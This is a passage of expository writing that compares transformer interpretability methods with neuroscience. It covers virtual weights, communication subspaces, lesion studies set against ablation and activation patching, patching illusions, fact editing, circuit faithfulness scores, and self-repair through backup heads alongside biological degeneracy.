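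Turner, Wu and Batson found weights like this in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, 2026). Its residual stream has 256 dimensions for a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They used a transcoder for the MLP and computed all the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million in total.

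The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting an "E" after "IN". But the strongest direct link from the token "IN" to any output promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. This link can only make the model's predictions worse. It usually does little harm, because contributions from the MLP and attention outweigh it.

Turner and colleagues therefore also score each virtual weight by its effectiveness, which is how much the model's output probabilities change when the weight is removed, and its helpfulness, which is how much worse the model then predicts text. The link from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the best links from "IN", and it is harmful, meaning the model predicts text better without it.

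Strong weights can also cancel each other. One feature in the model responds to line breaks in lists of computer code, yet its largest positive inputs come from the position in the text. The position information also reaches the feature through attention, with almost exactly the opposite effect, so the two add up to a nearly constant number. A researcher who read only the largest positive weights might wrongly conclude that the feature tracks position. The weights that matter include negative ones from other whitespace tokens, which keep the feature from responding to them.

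In other cases, the largest weights do mark useful connections. A feature for Chinese text, for example, has its largest weights on the fragments that the model uses to build Chinese characters. A large weight is therefore some evidence of a useful connection, but a researcher has to check it against what the model does on real text.

Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, meaning the model gave the correct token about 1% less probability on average. Removing 85% raised it by under 0.1 nats, but the remaining 15% are still about 50 million weights, far more than the original model has parameters. In a random sample of all the virtual weights, almost half helped the model on average, though many only slightly. Turner and colleagues conclude that interference is only part of the problem and that a better set of units might produce a sparser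 description. Other researchers avoid some of the difficulty by training models whose weights are mostly zero from the start.

### Communication subspaces in cortex

Neuroscientists have also described connections between populations by directions instead of individual synapses. In 2019 João Semedo and colleagues recorded from V1, the first visual area, and V2, the next one, in anaesthetised monkeys that were shown moving gratings. The activity in both areas varied even when the same grating appeared again, and the researchers asked how well they could predict the variation in V2 from the variation in V1. They used a linear rule,

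Y ≈ X B

where X contains the activity in V1, Y the activity in V2, and B a table of weights. For 100 cells in V1 and 30 in V2, B has 3,000 entries. They then restricted B to a low rank. With a rank of 2, every V2 cell's prediction has to come from the same two weighted sums of V1 activity.

A small number of such sums predicted V2 about as well as an unrestricted table. Semedo and colleagues called the corresponding directions a communication subspace. V1 activity can vary a lot outside this subspace with little relation to V2. For example, if V2 depends only on the sum of two V1 cells, a change of (1, 1) alters its input by 2, but a change of (3, −3) leaves it the same. The directions that predicted V2 also differed from those along which V1 itself varied most. Predicting one group of V1 cells from another took more dimensions, so the result was not just due to V1 activity being simple.

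An attention head has a similar structure. In GPT-2 small, the matrix W_O W_V maps 768 dimensions to 768 dimensions but has rank at most 64, because the head passes everything through a vector of 64 numbers. Changes to the stream outside the directions the head reads don't affect what it moves.

Language models show a parallel to the finding that V2 does not simply follow V1's largest fluctuations. Fernando and Guitchounts studied three models and compared the 64 strongest directions in one layer's output with the 64 to which the next layer is most sensitive. The overlap was close to that expected for random directions, which is about 0.016 (64/4,096) in a stream with 4,096 dimensions. They take this as support for the idea of a shared workspace in which neighbouring layers hardly coordinate. But much the same mismatch exists before training, so it can't be evidence that the models learned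 to route information selectively. The measure also covers only the strongest directions of whole layers, so two particular heads may still be strongly linked.

Semedo and colleagues inferred their communication subspace from correlations between V1 and V2 activity, which can also arise if a third area drives both, whereas an attention head's subspace follows from its weights. A communication subspace is also specific to a pair of areas, and V1 activity outside the directions related to V2 may never leave V1. But anything a transformer component adds to the residual stream remains available to every later layer unless something cancels it.

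### Is a circuit of subspaces already a population?

A Hopfieldian could argue that circuit researchers have adopted population-level explanation without admitting it. Name mover heads read from directions spread over all 768 coordinates of the stream. No coordinate has a role of its own, since rotating the coordinates leaves the model's behaviour the same. Even the strength of a connection, r·w, is geometric, because it depends only on the lengths of two vectors and the angle between them. A diagram of heads would then be a convenient summary of a representational space.

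This is partly right, because later components receive only the sum of what earlier ones wrote. If two heads write 2 and 1 along the same direction, a later head receives 3, just as it would if they wrote 1 and 2, so which head contributed what makes no difference for the rest of that pass. Wang and colleagues' circuit partly reflects this, because they group heads into classes and explain the task mainly by what each class contributes.

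But a virtual weight describes a relation between the weights of two components, and the stream's activity need not reveal it. Two models could have identical activity at some layer and differ in which heads read it. Path patching uses this distinction between the activity and the heads that read it. When Wang and colleagues changed the S-inhibition heads' output only where it entered the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John". Sending the same altered output to different heads could have produced a different result. Predicting the result requires knowing which heads read the output and through which of their inputs.

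A Hopfieldian can add these read directions to the description of the space. Shai and colleagues' fractal of beliefs gives a reason to do so, since its shape affects the model's behaviour only if later components can use it. But once the description specifies that one head reads a certain direction through its queries and another through its values, it contains the connections that a Sherringtonian would list. The two accounts then differ mainly in which part serves as the explanation and which as background.

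For the choice between "Mary" and "John", the connections seem to explain more. The stream at the end of the sentence contains the position of the first "John", but the model could use that position to copy the name as easily as to avoid it. The model avoids the name because the information enters the name movers' queries in a direction that lowers their attention to the name. This is a Sherringtonian explanation whose parts communicate through distributed signals, and Sherringtonians who accept population codes have no reason to reject it.

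Their case is weaker if the mere existence of a connection is supposed to explain something. The link from "IN" to "utions" is strong but has almost no influence on what the model predicts, and many of the worm's synapses produced no measurable response. In both systems, researchers had to observe activity or intervene on it to tell which connections mattered.

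## Lesions, ablation and activation patching

Neurologists have long studied people after strokes and injuries to learn which parts of the brain matter. If patients with damage in one place can no longer speak, neurologists infer that speech requires that place. Interpretability researchers reason in much the same way when they ablate a component of a transformer, removing its contribution to see what changes. Ablation is far more precise than a stroke, but imprecision causes only some of the errors in lesion studies.

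### How brain damage can mislead

A stroke damages the tissue that a blocked artery supplies, so regions that share an artery are often damaged together. Suppose a task needs region A, and every stroke that reaches A destroys either its left or its right half, along with a neighbouring region B that the task doesn't need. Of ten patients who fail the task, all ten have damage to B, but only about five have damage to any given spot in A. A test that examines one spot at a time will therefore link the failure most closely to B.

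Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, measured the size of this error with scans of 581 stroke patients. For each of 90,469 points in the brain, they assumed that a function depended on that point alone, labelled patients impaired if their stroke covered it, and ran the standard test. The centre of the region the test identified was on average 15.7 millimetres from the true point, far enough to land in a different lobe. The errors followed the branching of the arteries, so a larger study would not average them out.

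They also simulated a function that usually fails when a stroke damages enough of either of two separate areas. The standard test placed this function mostly outside both, around the superior temporal gyrus. A classifier that used the damage at all points together found the two areas. *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* reports the same contrast in more recent simulations. Nachev (2014), in *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis*, rejects reading this contrast as support for the Hopfieldian view. The main reason to analyse all the points together is the structure of the lesions, and it would apply even if every function had a single location.

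Experimenters can choose where to intervene in an animal's brain, but the intervention may disturb other areas. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. The rats performed badly when a drug silenced a small part of their motor cortex. But rats that had permanently lost motor cortex performed as well as before the lesion when tested five to ten days after it. One rat went through both procedures, and only the drug impaired it, even though the lesion was much larger.

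The same thing happened in zebra finches. Silencing the region Nif reduced the birds' song to something like a young bird's babble, but birds with a permanent Nif lesion sang almost normally when they resumed singing two days later. Nif excites HVC, a region that helps generate the song. Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC in four birds and found that its activity changed immediately after the lesion but returned to its old pattern within days. The birds recovered without relearning the song, apparently because HVC adjusted to the missing input. Temporary silencing had therefore made Nif look more important to the song than it was. Silencing can disturb nearby cells as well as distant areas. *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* describes how silencing cells in a monkey's visual cortex with light destabilised the responses of neighbouring cells that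 the light had not targeted.

### Double dissociations without modules

Even after a clean lesion, the deficit can be hard to interpret. Walking and running use the same knee, but a person with a damaged knee may be able to walk and not run, because running demands more of it. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one patient does much worse on task 1 and another does much worse on task 2. Difficulty alone can't easily explain both deficits, so neuropsychologists have often concluded that the tasks use separate modules.

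*Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria) gives an example from reading: one patient could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while another could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) reproduced this pattern in a neural network that pronounces words via their meaning and has no separable components. Damaging the connections from the letters mainly impaired abstract words, while damaging the connections of "clean-up" units, which help the network settle on an exact meaning, mainly impaired concrete words. Concrete words relied more on the clean-up units because they had more semantic features in this network.

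Bullinaria replies that the two damaged locations contribute differently to the two kinds of word, and that the dispute is mostly about whether to call those locations modules. That objection is harder to make against *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024), because both deficits came from random damage to the same set of connections. They trained ten simpler networks, made ten copies of each, and randomly removed between 10% and 80% of the connections from letters to meaning. Most of the damaged networks did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words.

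Chance may explain much of this. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* attributes similar results in another network to the two tails of a bell curve. If random damage happens to affect two tasks unequally, a large enough group of patients will include extreme cases in both directions, and researchers are most likely to write about those cases.

### Every transistor in a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscience methods on a machine that people already understand, the MOS 6502. This processor was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Engineers had photographed the chip and reconstructed its wiring accurately enough for a simulation to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three behaviours. They forced each of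 the chip's 3,510 transistors permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether the processor still drew the first frame of each game.

| Result of the lesion | Transistors |
|---|---|
| No game affected | 1,565 |
| One game stopped | 186 |
| Two games stopped | 200 |
| All three games stopped | 1,560 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) Transistors make up parts such as adders, which add binary digits in any program that uses them. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might still conclude that some of the 186 are Donkey Kong transistors. When a lesion stops only Donkey Kong, that result depends as much on what the game's start-up code happens to use as on the transistor.

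The 1,565 lesions without effect are also ambiguous. Some of these transistors may do nothing during start-up, and some may have backups, which damaging one transistor at a time can't reveal. Others may work well enough when stuck on but not when stuck off. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if the chip repeated a single operation, such as one sum.

They also tried methods that only observe activity. A few transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel, although the five they examined had no direct role in setting it. They then summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns, some of which tracked the clock signal and the switch between reading and writing memory. These are real and important variables in the chip, but finding them did little to explain how it processes information. The experiment therefore counts against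 naive use of population methods as well as lesions.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain is very different from a processor. But their access to the chip was as good as a researcher's access to a transformer, which means poor measurement can't be why these methods explained so little.

### What replaces the missing activation

To ablate part of a transformer, a researcher changes an activation during a forward pass and lets the later layers compute with the changed value. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs, and resample ablation sets it to its value on another input, usually chosen at random.

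The choice of replacement value can greatly affect the result. Suppose a component has the value 9 on French text and 11 on English text, and a later neuron subtracts 10 to get −1 or +1. Zero ablation changes the neuron's result to −10, ten times its normal magnitude. Mean ablation changes it to 0, which removes the information about language but is a value that never occurs on real text. Resampling gives −1 or +1, which are both normal. If the two languages are equally common, though, half of the random draws leave the value unchanged, so the average effect is half what it would be if the researcher always inserted a value from the other language.

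Activation patching gives the researcher control over this substitution. Take the clean prompt "The capital of France is" and the corrupted prompt "The capital of Italy is". Let m be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". If the researcher copies a component's activation from the corrupted run into the clean run, its effect is

effect = (m_clean − m_patched) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

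If m is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted one and 2 after patching, the effect is 2/8, or 25%. The researcher can also copy the clean activation into the corrupted run and measure how much of the difference it restores:

effect = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

If patching raises m from −4 to −1, the effect is 3/8, or 37.5%. Both formulas can give values below zero or above 100%, since a component may push towards the wrong answer or overshoot.

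Patching only detects components whose activity differs between the two prompts. A head that recognises questions about capital cities responds the same way whether the question is about France or Italy, so patching it has no effect, although the model may need it to answer. Zero ablation might reveal such a head. The two methods therefore measure different things, even when researchers describe both results by saying that a component is important.

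### Two components, two logics

Components can also hide each other's effects. Suppose the output is 1 if component A or component B is on, and both are on in the clean run. Ablating A alone changes nothing because B is still on, and vice versa. If the output instead requires both A and B, ablating either one removes 100% of it, so the two effects add up to 200%.

Patching clean values into the corrupted run gives the opposite result. With OR, restoring either A or B alone restores the whole output. With AND, restoring only one has no effect because the other is still off.

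| Intervention | Effect under OR | Effect under AND |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate A only | 0% | 100% |
| Ablate B only | 0% | 100% |
| Ablate both | 100% | 100% |
| Restore A only | 100% | 0% |
| Restore B only | 100% | 0% |
| Restore both | 100% | 100% |

When either of two components, A or B, is enough to produce a behavior (OR), a researcher who only ablates them one at a time will conclude that both are irrelevant. When the behavior needs both components (AND), a researcher who only restores them one at a time will conclude the same. Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda made this point in a 2024 guide to activation patching. Using both ablation and restoration tells the two cases apart.

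Brains contain examples of both. The two-area function that Mah and colleagues simulated is an AND, because damage to either area was usually enough to cause the deficit. *Methods matter*, a review of lesion techniques in animals, describes something closer to an OR. The frontal eye field and the superior colliculus can each trigger rapid eye movements. Permanently losing one causes only temporary problems, but losing both causes lasting ones.

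The same connections can implement different logic on different prompts. Suppose a later neuron fires when its total input reaches 5. If A and B contribute 6 each, either is enough, so they form an OR. If another prompt makes them contribute 3 each, the neuron needs both, so they form an AND. In a transformer, each of two heads could therefore look irrelevant when ablated alone on one prompt and indispensable on the next.

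One remedy is to average a component's effect over every order in which the researcher could remove the components. Under OR, removing A has no effect if it goes first and a 100% effect if it goes second, so its average is 50%. Under AND, the effects are reversed, so the average is also 50%. These averages, called Shapley values, divide the credit fairly and always add up to the total effect, but they do not distinguish OR from AND. Calculating them exactly also requires testing every subset of the components, which is feasible only when there are few of them.

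Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* uses a definition of causation in which X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. When the output is A OR B, A meets this definition, because changing A changes the output if B is held off. Ablating A while B is on leaves the output unchanged, but this doesn't show that A has no causal role.

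### What precise tools solve

Exact access to a transformer removes several problems of lesion studies. Researchers can choose which heads to ablate together, whereas the damage from a stroke depends on which artery is blocked. An ablation also doesn't spread to neighbouring components the way silencing did in the monkey's visual cortex. Researchers can restore the model and run thousands of prompts with and without the same component. With enough repetition, they can see that a chance dissociation, like those in the damaged reading networks, is part of a distribution and not a special case.

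Effects on later parts of the system remain, but they become measurable. Removing a head changes the input of everything after it in the same pass, just as silencing Nif changed HVC. A researcher can record these changes, or use path patching to isolate a direct effect. What the model lacks is the finches' recovery period. Its weights stay the same after the ablation, so every ablation resembles Otchy and colleagues' temporary silencing more than their permanent lesions. (Some components do compensate within the same pass.)

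The songbird results also suggest why the choice of baseline matters. In Otchy and colleagues' computer model of HVC, removing the input from Nif left many neurons below their firing threshold, and the sequence of activity slowed down or stopped. If an experimenter could have replaced Nif's activity with a steady average, HVC might have stayed above threshold and the song might have stayed intact. In a transformer, researchers can compare zero ablation with mean ablation of the same component. If zero ablation has a large effect and mean ablation a small one, that suggests later layers depend more on the component's average output than on the information it carries.

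Ablating a single neuron can also damage several unrelated features at once, if the neuron is polysemantic. The researcher then knows exactly which neuron was ablated but not which feature's loss caused the error.

### States the network never produces

An exact intervention can still put a network into an unnatural state. Suppose a network represents the four seasons as (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which lie on a circle. Mean ablation replaces the activation with their average, (0, 0), which represents no season. Patching only the first coordinate from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is also off the circle, although each coordinate has a normal value.

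In 2025 Satchel Grant and colleagues showed, by theory and experiment, that common interventions often move activations away from their natural distribution. They call a departure harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect the behaviour, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs leave dormant, so that the output changes through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Even a large departure can therefore be harmless if it stays within those directions, while a small one can be pernicious if it pushes a neuron past its threshold.

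Grant and colleagues also modified a training objective for interventions to keep patched activations closer to natural ones, which reduced the divergence while preserving the interventions' usefulness. Resample ablation is a simpler precaution because it copies an activation that really occurred, but the resulting combination of activations can still be unnatural. For example, inserting a head's output from a sentence about Italy while the model processes a sentence about France combines that output with activations that would never accompany it in ordinary text.

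The way researchers corrupt a prompt raises the same issue. In 2023, Fred Zhang and Nanda compared two methods: adding random noise to the vectors of the key tokens, and replacing those tokens with similar ones. They found that the two methods could point to different components, and recommended replacing tokens because noise can take the model outside its usual range of activity.

### A direction that works but is not in use

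Researchers often patch only one direction within a component's activation, hoping to isolate a single feature. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Nanda showed that patching a direction can change the output as predicted even when the model doesn't use that direction for the task.

A small network shows how this can happen. It receives a number x and outputs the same number. One of its layers has two neurons. The first always equals x, but nothing reads it. The second is always 0, but the output would respond to it with a weight of 2. The input actually reaches the output by a route that bypasses this layer:

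output = 2 × (second neuron) + x

The layer is at (3, 0) when x is 3 and at (5, 0) when x is 5. Replacing the whole layer's activity in the first run with that from the second gives (5, 0), and the output stays at 3, which correctly shows that the layer has no role. Patching only the layer's position along the diagonal between the two neurons, so that it matches the second run, moves the layer from (3, 0) to (4, 1). The output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, the same as it would be if the diagonal carried the value of x.

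The diagonal succeeds by combining a neuron that carries information about the feature but has no influence on behaviour with one that influences behaviour but carries no such information. Millière and Buckner list three conditions for an activation to represent a feature: it carries information about the feature, it influences behaviour in a task-relevant way, and it can misrepresent the feature. The diagonal appears to meet the first two, although neither neuron meets both.

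Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on a task of choosing between two names. Patching a direction in one MLP layer changed the model's preference, but most of the effect vanished when they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers. They also connected such illusions with fact editing, where changing the weights can have much the same effect as patching one direction.

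Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They also attributed the reported cases to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Their reply gives good reason not to use the definition as a general test of whether an explanation is false. It doesn't change the conclusion about the small network, because the second neuron there never varies on any normal input. Patching the whole layer would expose the error in that network, as would checking whether the influential part of the direction ever changes without intervention.

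Denis Sutter and colleagues found in 2025 that, under fairly mild assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they allow an arbitrarily complex nonlinear map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. They achieved a perfect match on the name task even in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. A successful intervention is therefore evidence for an algorithm only if the map is restricted in some way, such as being linear, and that restriction needs its own justification.

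### Locating a fact and changing it

An intervention that locates information may seem to show where to change it. In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues used noise to corrupt the name of a subject, such as the Space Needle, then restored single activations to see which ones brought back the right answer. The strongest effects were often in middle-layer MLPs, at the last token of the subject's name. They therefore edited the weights of one such MLP, and the model then gave a new answer for the fact.

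Peter Hase and colleagues tested that reasoning in 2023 by comparing where restoration had the strongest effect for each fact with where an edit worked best. The two were almost unrelated. An edit could succeed at a layer where restoration had little effect, and the choice of layer predicted success far better than the restoration results did. They found some relation when they made the editing task more like the restoration experiment, but the layer was still the better predictor.

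Restoration tests whether a layer's clean activation is enough to recover the answer, while editing tests whether a change to the layer can override it. If an early layer contributes 4 towards the old answer, editing a later layer to contribute 6 towards a new one can still change the output, even if that later layer normally contributes nothing. So an edit can succeed in a layer that didn't hold the fact, and the layer that restoration identifies may not be the best one to edit.

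Localisation may still help with editing if it identifies the right mechanism. In 2024 Phillip Guo and colleagues distinguished components that retrieve a fact from components that merely affect the final answer. Edits to the retrieval components were more robust when the researchers rephrased the question or retrained the model on related facts. Taken with Hase and colleagues' study, this result suggests that a strong effect on the output is a poor guide to editing, but that a more detailed account of what each component does may be a good one.

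### The same circuit, different scores

A circuit's faithfulness score is the share of the model's performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Researchers measuring it can remove whole components or only the connections between them, replace activations with averages or with values from another prompt, and treat token positions together or separately. In 2024 Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders found that seemingly minor changes in these choices had large effects on the scores of published circuits, including the one for choosing between two names.

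Some of these differences can reasonably be explained by how much information the ablation removes. Replacing everything outside the circuit with averages over similar sentences keeps whatever those sentences have in common, which the circuit would have to supply if the replacements were zeros. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation helps define the task that the circuit has to perform. A score of 87% is therefore incomplete unless the ablation method is reported with it.

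The result also depends on how researchers average across prompts. Suppose the full model's score difference is 1 on one prompt and 9 on another, while the circuit's is 2 and 7. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 4.5/5, or 90%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 200% and 78%, which average to 139%.

An ablation can change a model's scores substantially while barely changing its probabilities. If the right answer leads its only rival by 10 points before an ablation and by 6 afterwards, the lead has fallen by 40%, but the probability of the right answer has dropped only from 99.995% to 99.75%. The probability is the better guide to whether users will notice the ablation, while the scores are usually more useful for tracing a mechanism.

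### Which conclusions hold, and for whom

An ablation directly supports a narrow claim about how much a measure changed when one activation was replaced with another, on particular inputs and with the rest of the network in a particular state. In a transformer, this claim can be exact. A large effect also shows that the output depended on the difference between the original activation and its replacement, though possibly through a pathway that became active only because of the replacement.

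A null result doesn't show that a component is irrelevant, because another component may be enough to produce the behavior by itself. Researchers have to test other tasks before claiming that a component is specific to one, as the supposed Donkey Kong transistors illustrate. To say what a component computes, they need to predict the results of several interventions, including ones that should have no effect.

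Of the surviving problems, interactions affect circuit claims more than population claims, because circuit claims assign roles to individual parts. If heads A and B each write 6 along the same direction and a later neuron needs 5, ablating either head alone changes nothing, but removing the direction from the residual stream after both have written to it silences the neuron. A population claim about that direction doesn't require knowing which head was responsible. Population claims lose this advantage if the network keeps the same information in two directions, because each direction can then make up for the loss of the other.

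Population claims are more prone to illusions and unnatural states. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so a researcher can ablate all of them and report every result. A 768-dimensional space contains infinitely many directions, and an optimiser searching for one with the desired effect may find a direction that works only because of the intervention. Partial patches also create combinations like (1, 1) in the seasons example, whereas swapping a head's whole output inserts a vector that the head has produced. Circuits whose nodes are features have the same weakness, because those nodes are directions.

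The choice of prompts, baseline and measure affects both kinds of claim. For population claims, testing a direction on prompts not used to find it guards against overfitting. This test would not detect the diagonal in the kind of illusion Makelov and colleagues describe, because the diagonal works for every x. Detecting it requires comparing the patched state with the states the network reaches without patching.

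## Self-repair in transformers and degeneracy in biological circuits

A component can seem unimportant in an ablation because other parts of the network make up for its loss. When this happens within the same forward pass, interpretability researchers call it self-repair. Biologists have studied compensation for much longer, but they apply the idea to several phenomena, only some of which have a counterpart in a transformer.

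### Different parts, same function

Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally defined degeneracy in 2001 as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. Redundancy means that several identical elements serve the same function, a distinction that *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* also makes. A lift and a staircase are degenerate because they are different structures that both lead to the third floor. The stairs still work in a power cut, whereas a redundant second lift would stop along with the first. Cells also have more than one way to produce ATP, the molecule that powers them, and *A probabilistic and context-dependent cell culture modelling framework for regulatory toxicology* points out that the routes differ in efficiency and by-products.

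The standard example of degeneracy in neuroscience is the pyloric rhythm, which a small group of neurons generates to move food through the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, varying the cell properties and synapse strengths. About 450,000 of them, or 2%, produced a rhythm within the range measured in real lobsters, and some of these had very different cells and synapses. According to *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, recordings confirmed that animals with different circuits show the same rhythm. In newer simulations that also required closely similar timing, seven of the 15 parameters still covered more than 94% of their allowed range, as *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports.

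Circuits with the same output can react differently to a disturbance. Suppose a circuit's output is the product of two connection strengths. Strengths of 2 and 6 give 12, and so do 3 and 4. If a drug adds 1 to the first strength, the outputs become 18 and 16. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* recommends disturbing circuits to expose differences that don't show up during normal activity.

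The pyloric results are comparisons between individuals. They show that different lobsters can produce the same rhythm with different circuits, but not that any one lobster could keep producing it after losing a synapse.

An individual can also recover slowly as its connections change. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023) permanently silenced some of the inhibitory neurons in a circuit that zebra finches need for singing. The birds sang badly for about two months and then regained their song, although the neurons were still silent and the circuit's activity had only partly returned to normal. The finches in Otchy and colleagues' study, which had lost the region Nif, recovered in only days.

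Some recovery is too fast for that. In 2016 Nuo Li and colleagues used light to briefly silence the anterior lateral motor cortex on one side of the brain while mice waited to lick left or right. When the light went off, the activity quickly returned to what it would have been without the silencing, and the mice could still lick in the correct direction. After the researchers silenced both sides, the activity no longer distinguished left from right. The undisturbed hemisphere had therefore supplied the information that restored the other one within a single trial.

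Silencing a brain area can have a weak effect even if no other area compensates for it. In *The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action*, silencing either of two areas that control a mouse's forelimb affected performance less than silencing both. The other area may have compensated, or it may have been doing the same job all along.

### What an ablation should cost

To measure self-repair, researchers need to know how much an ablation would cost if nothing compensated for it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, start with a component's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the logit of the correct token without passing through any later component. (The logit is a token's score before the model converts scores to probabilities.) Self-repair is then

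self-repair = direct effect − drop in the logit after ablation

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 7.0 and one head contributes 2.0 of it directly. Without compensation, ablating the head would lower the logit to 5.0. If it falls only to 6.4, self-repair is the difference between 6.4 and 5.0, or 1.4.

Part of this may come from the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. A head that helps to predict the right token often writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing its output makes the stream shorter. If the length falls by a tenth, normalisation scales up everything that remains by a factor of 10/9, and the remaining 5.0 becomes 5.56. That accounts for 0.56 of the 1.4, and the other 0.84 must come from changes in later heads and MLPs.

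Rushing and Nanda's formula for a head with nothing after it except normalisation gives the same result:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

S and S′ are the normalisation factors before and after the ablation. Here the change is 7.0/9 − (10/9) × 2.0, or −1.44, so the loss is 0.56 smaller than the expected 2.0.

When a helpful head has a small direct effect, normalisation can make ablating it raise the logit. If the head contributes 0.1 to a logit of 7 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the remaining 6.9 grows to 7.04. Rushing and Nanda saw such increases when they zero-ablated a last-layer head in Pythia-160M. They also tested another head in that model on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Zero ablation shortened the residual stream on all of these tokens, and resample ablation did so on 91%.

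They estimate that normalisation contributes around 30% on average, but they describe this sometimes as a share of the head's direct effect and sometimes as a share of the self-repair. The distinction matters because, in the worked example, normalisation accounts for 28% of the direct effect and 40% of the self-repair. They limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 before averaging, and call the result directional rather than precise.

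The measure only makes sense for components that contribute directly to the answer. The heads in the indirect-object circuit that keep the name movers from attending to "John" have little direct effect. If such a head has a direct effect of 0.1 and ablating it lowers the correct answer's logit by 2.0, the formula gives a self-repair of −1.9, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage.

### Backup heads and suppressing heads

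Researchers first saw self-repair in this circuit. When Wang, Variengien and colleagues ablated the three heads that copy "Mary" to the output of GPT-2 small, other heads, which they called backup name movers, began to copy the name.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the handover in more detail. With all heads intact, the logit of "Mary" exceeded that of "John" by 2.57 on their prompts. Ablating the three name movers reduced the difference only to 2.29, because the combined direct contribution of the eight backup heads roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers but held the backups at their original output, the difference fell by a further 0.57. This is good evidence that the backups' response helps to preserve the answer. The further drop is only about half of the 1.11 increase in the backups' contribution, presumably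 because other parts of the model compensate when the backups can't.

Backups are hard to find in an intact model because ablating one alone changes little. Gong and colleagues instead ranked every head by how much its ablation effect grew after the name movers were removed. In this ranking, a randomly chosen backup came above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model reached 67%. Ablating three other heads did similar overall damage but did not expose the backups, so the backups' response depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is disturbed.

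The method works less well outside this circuit. Gong and colleagues tested it on 12 further cases, some involving heads that continue repeated text, and compared its scores with how much repair each head provided. The correlation was positive in 11 cases but averaged only 0.12.

Backup heads provide only part of the repair, even in the original task. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), Callum McDougall and colleagues studied two heads in GPT-2 small that normally lower the score of a name the model is about to predict. When the name movers are missing, these heads have less to suppress. Their reduced suppression explained 39% of the self-repair.

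This could produce the figures in the worked example without any backup. If a head adds 2.0 to the logit and a later head responds by subtracting 1.4, together they add 0.6. Ablating the first head also stops the second from subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.6. The formula gives a self-repair of 1.4, although no other component has replaced the first head's contribution.

### From one task to ordinary text

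In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used resample ablation on one layer at a time for each of 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute far more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

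MLPs in late layers also contributed. They normally lower the score of the most likely token, but they lowered it less after an ablation. For ablations in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit, the same share as in the worked example (1.4 out of 2.0). The mix changed with depth, and after ablations at layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from the MLPs, so the image of heads growing back doesn't fit there.

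Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 small has backup heads because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But Chinchilla 7B repaired itself although its developers trained it without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair, though it may strengthen it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself may sometimes break a component, which would favour networks that keep working when a component fails.

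Rushing and Nanda moved from factual prompts to ordinary text and from whole layers to single heads. They measured every head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens and repeated the test on several other models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens, from almost none to more than the original direct effect.

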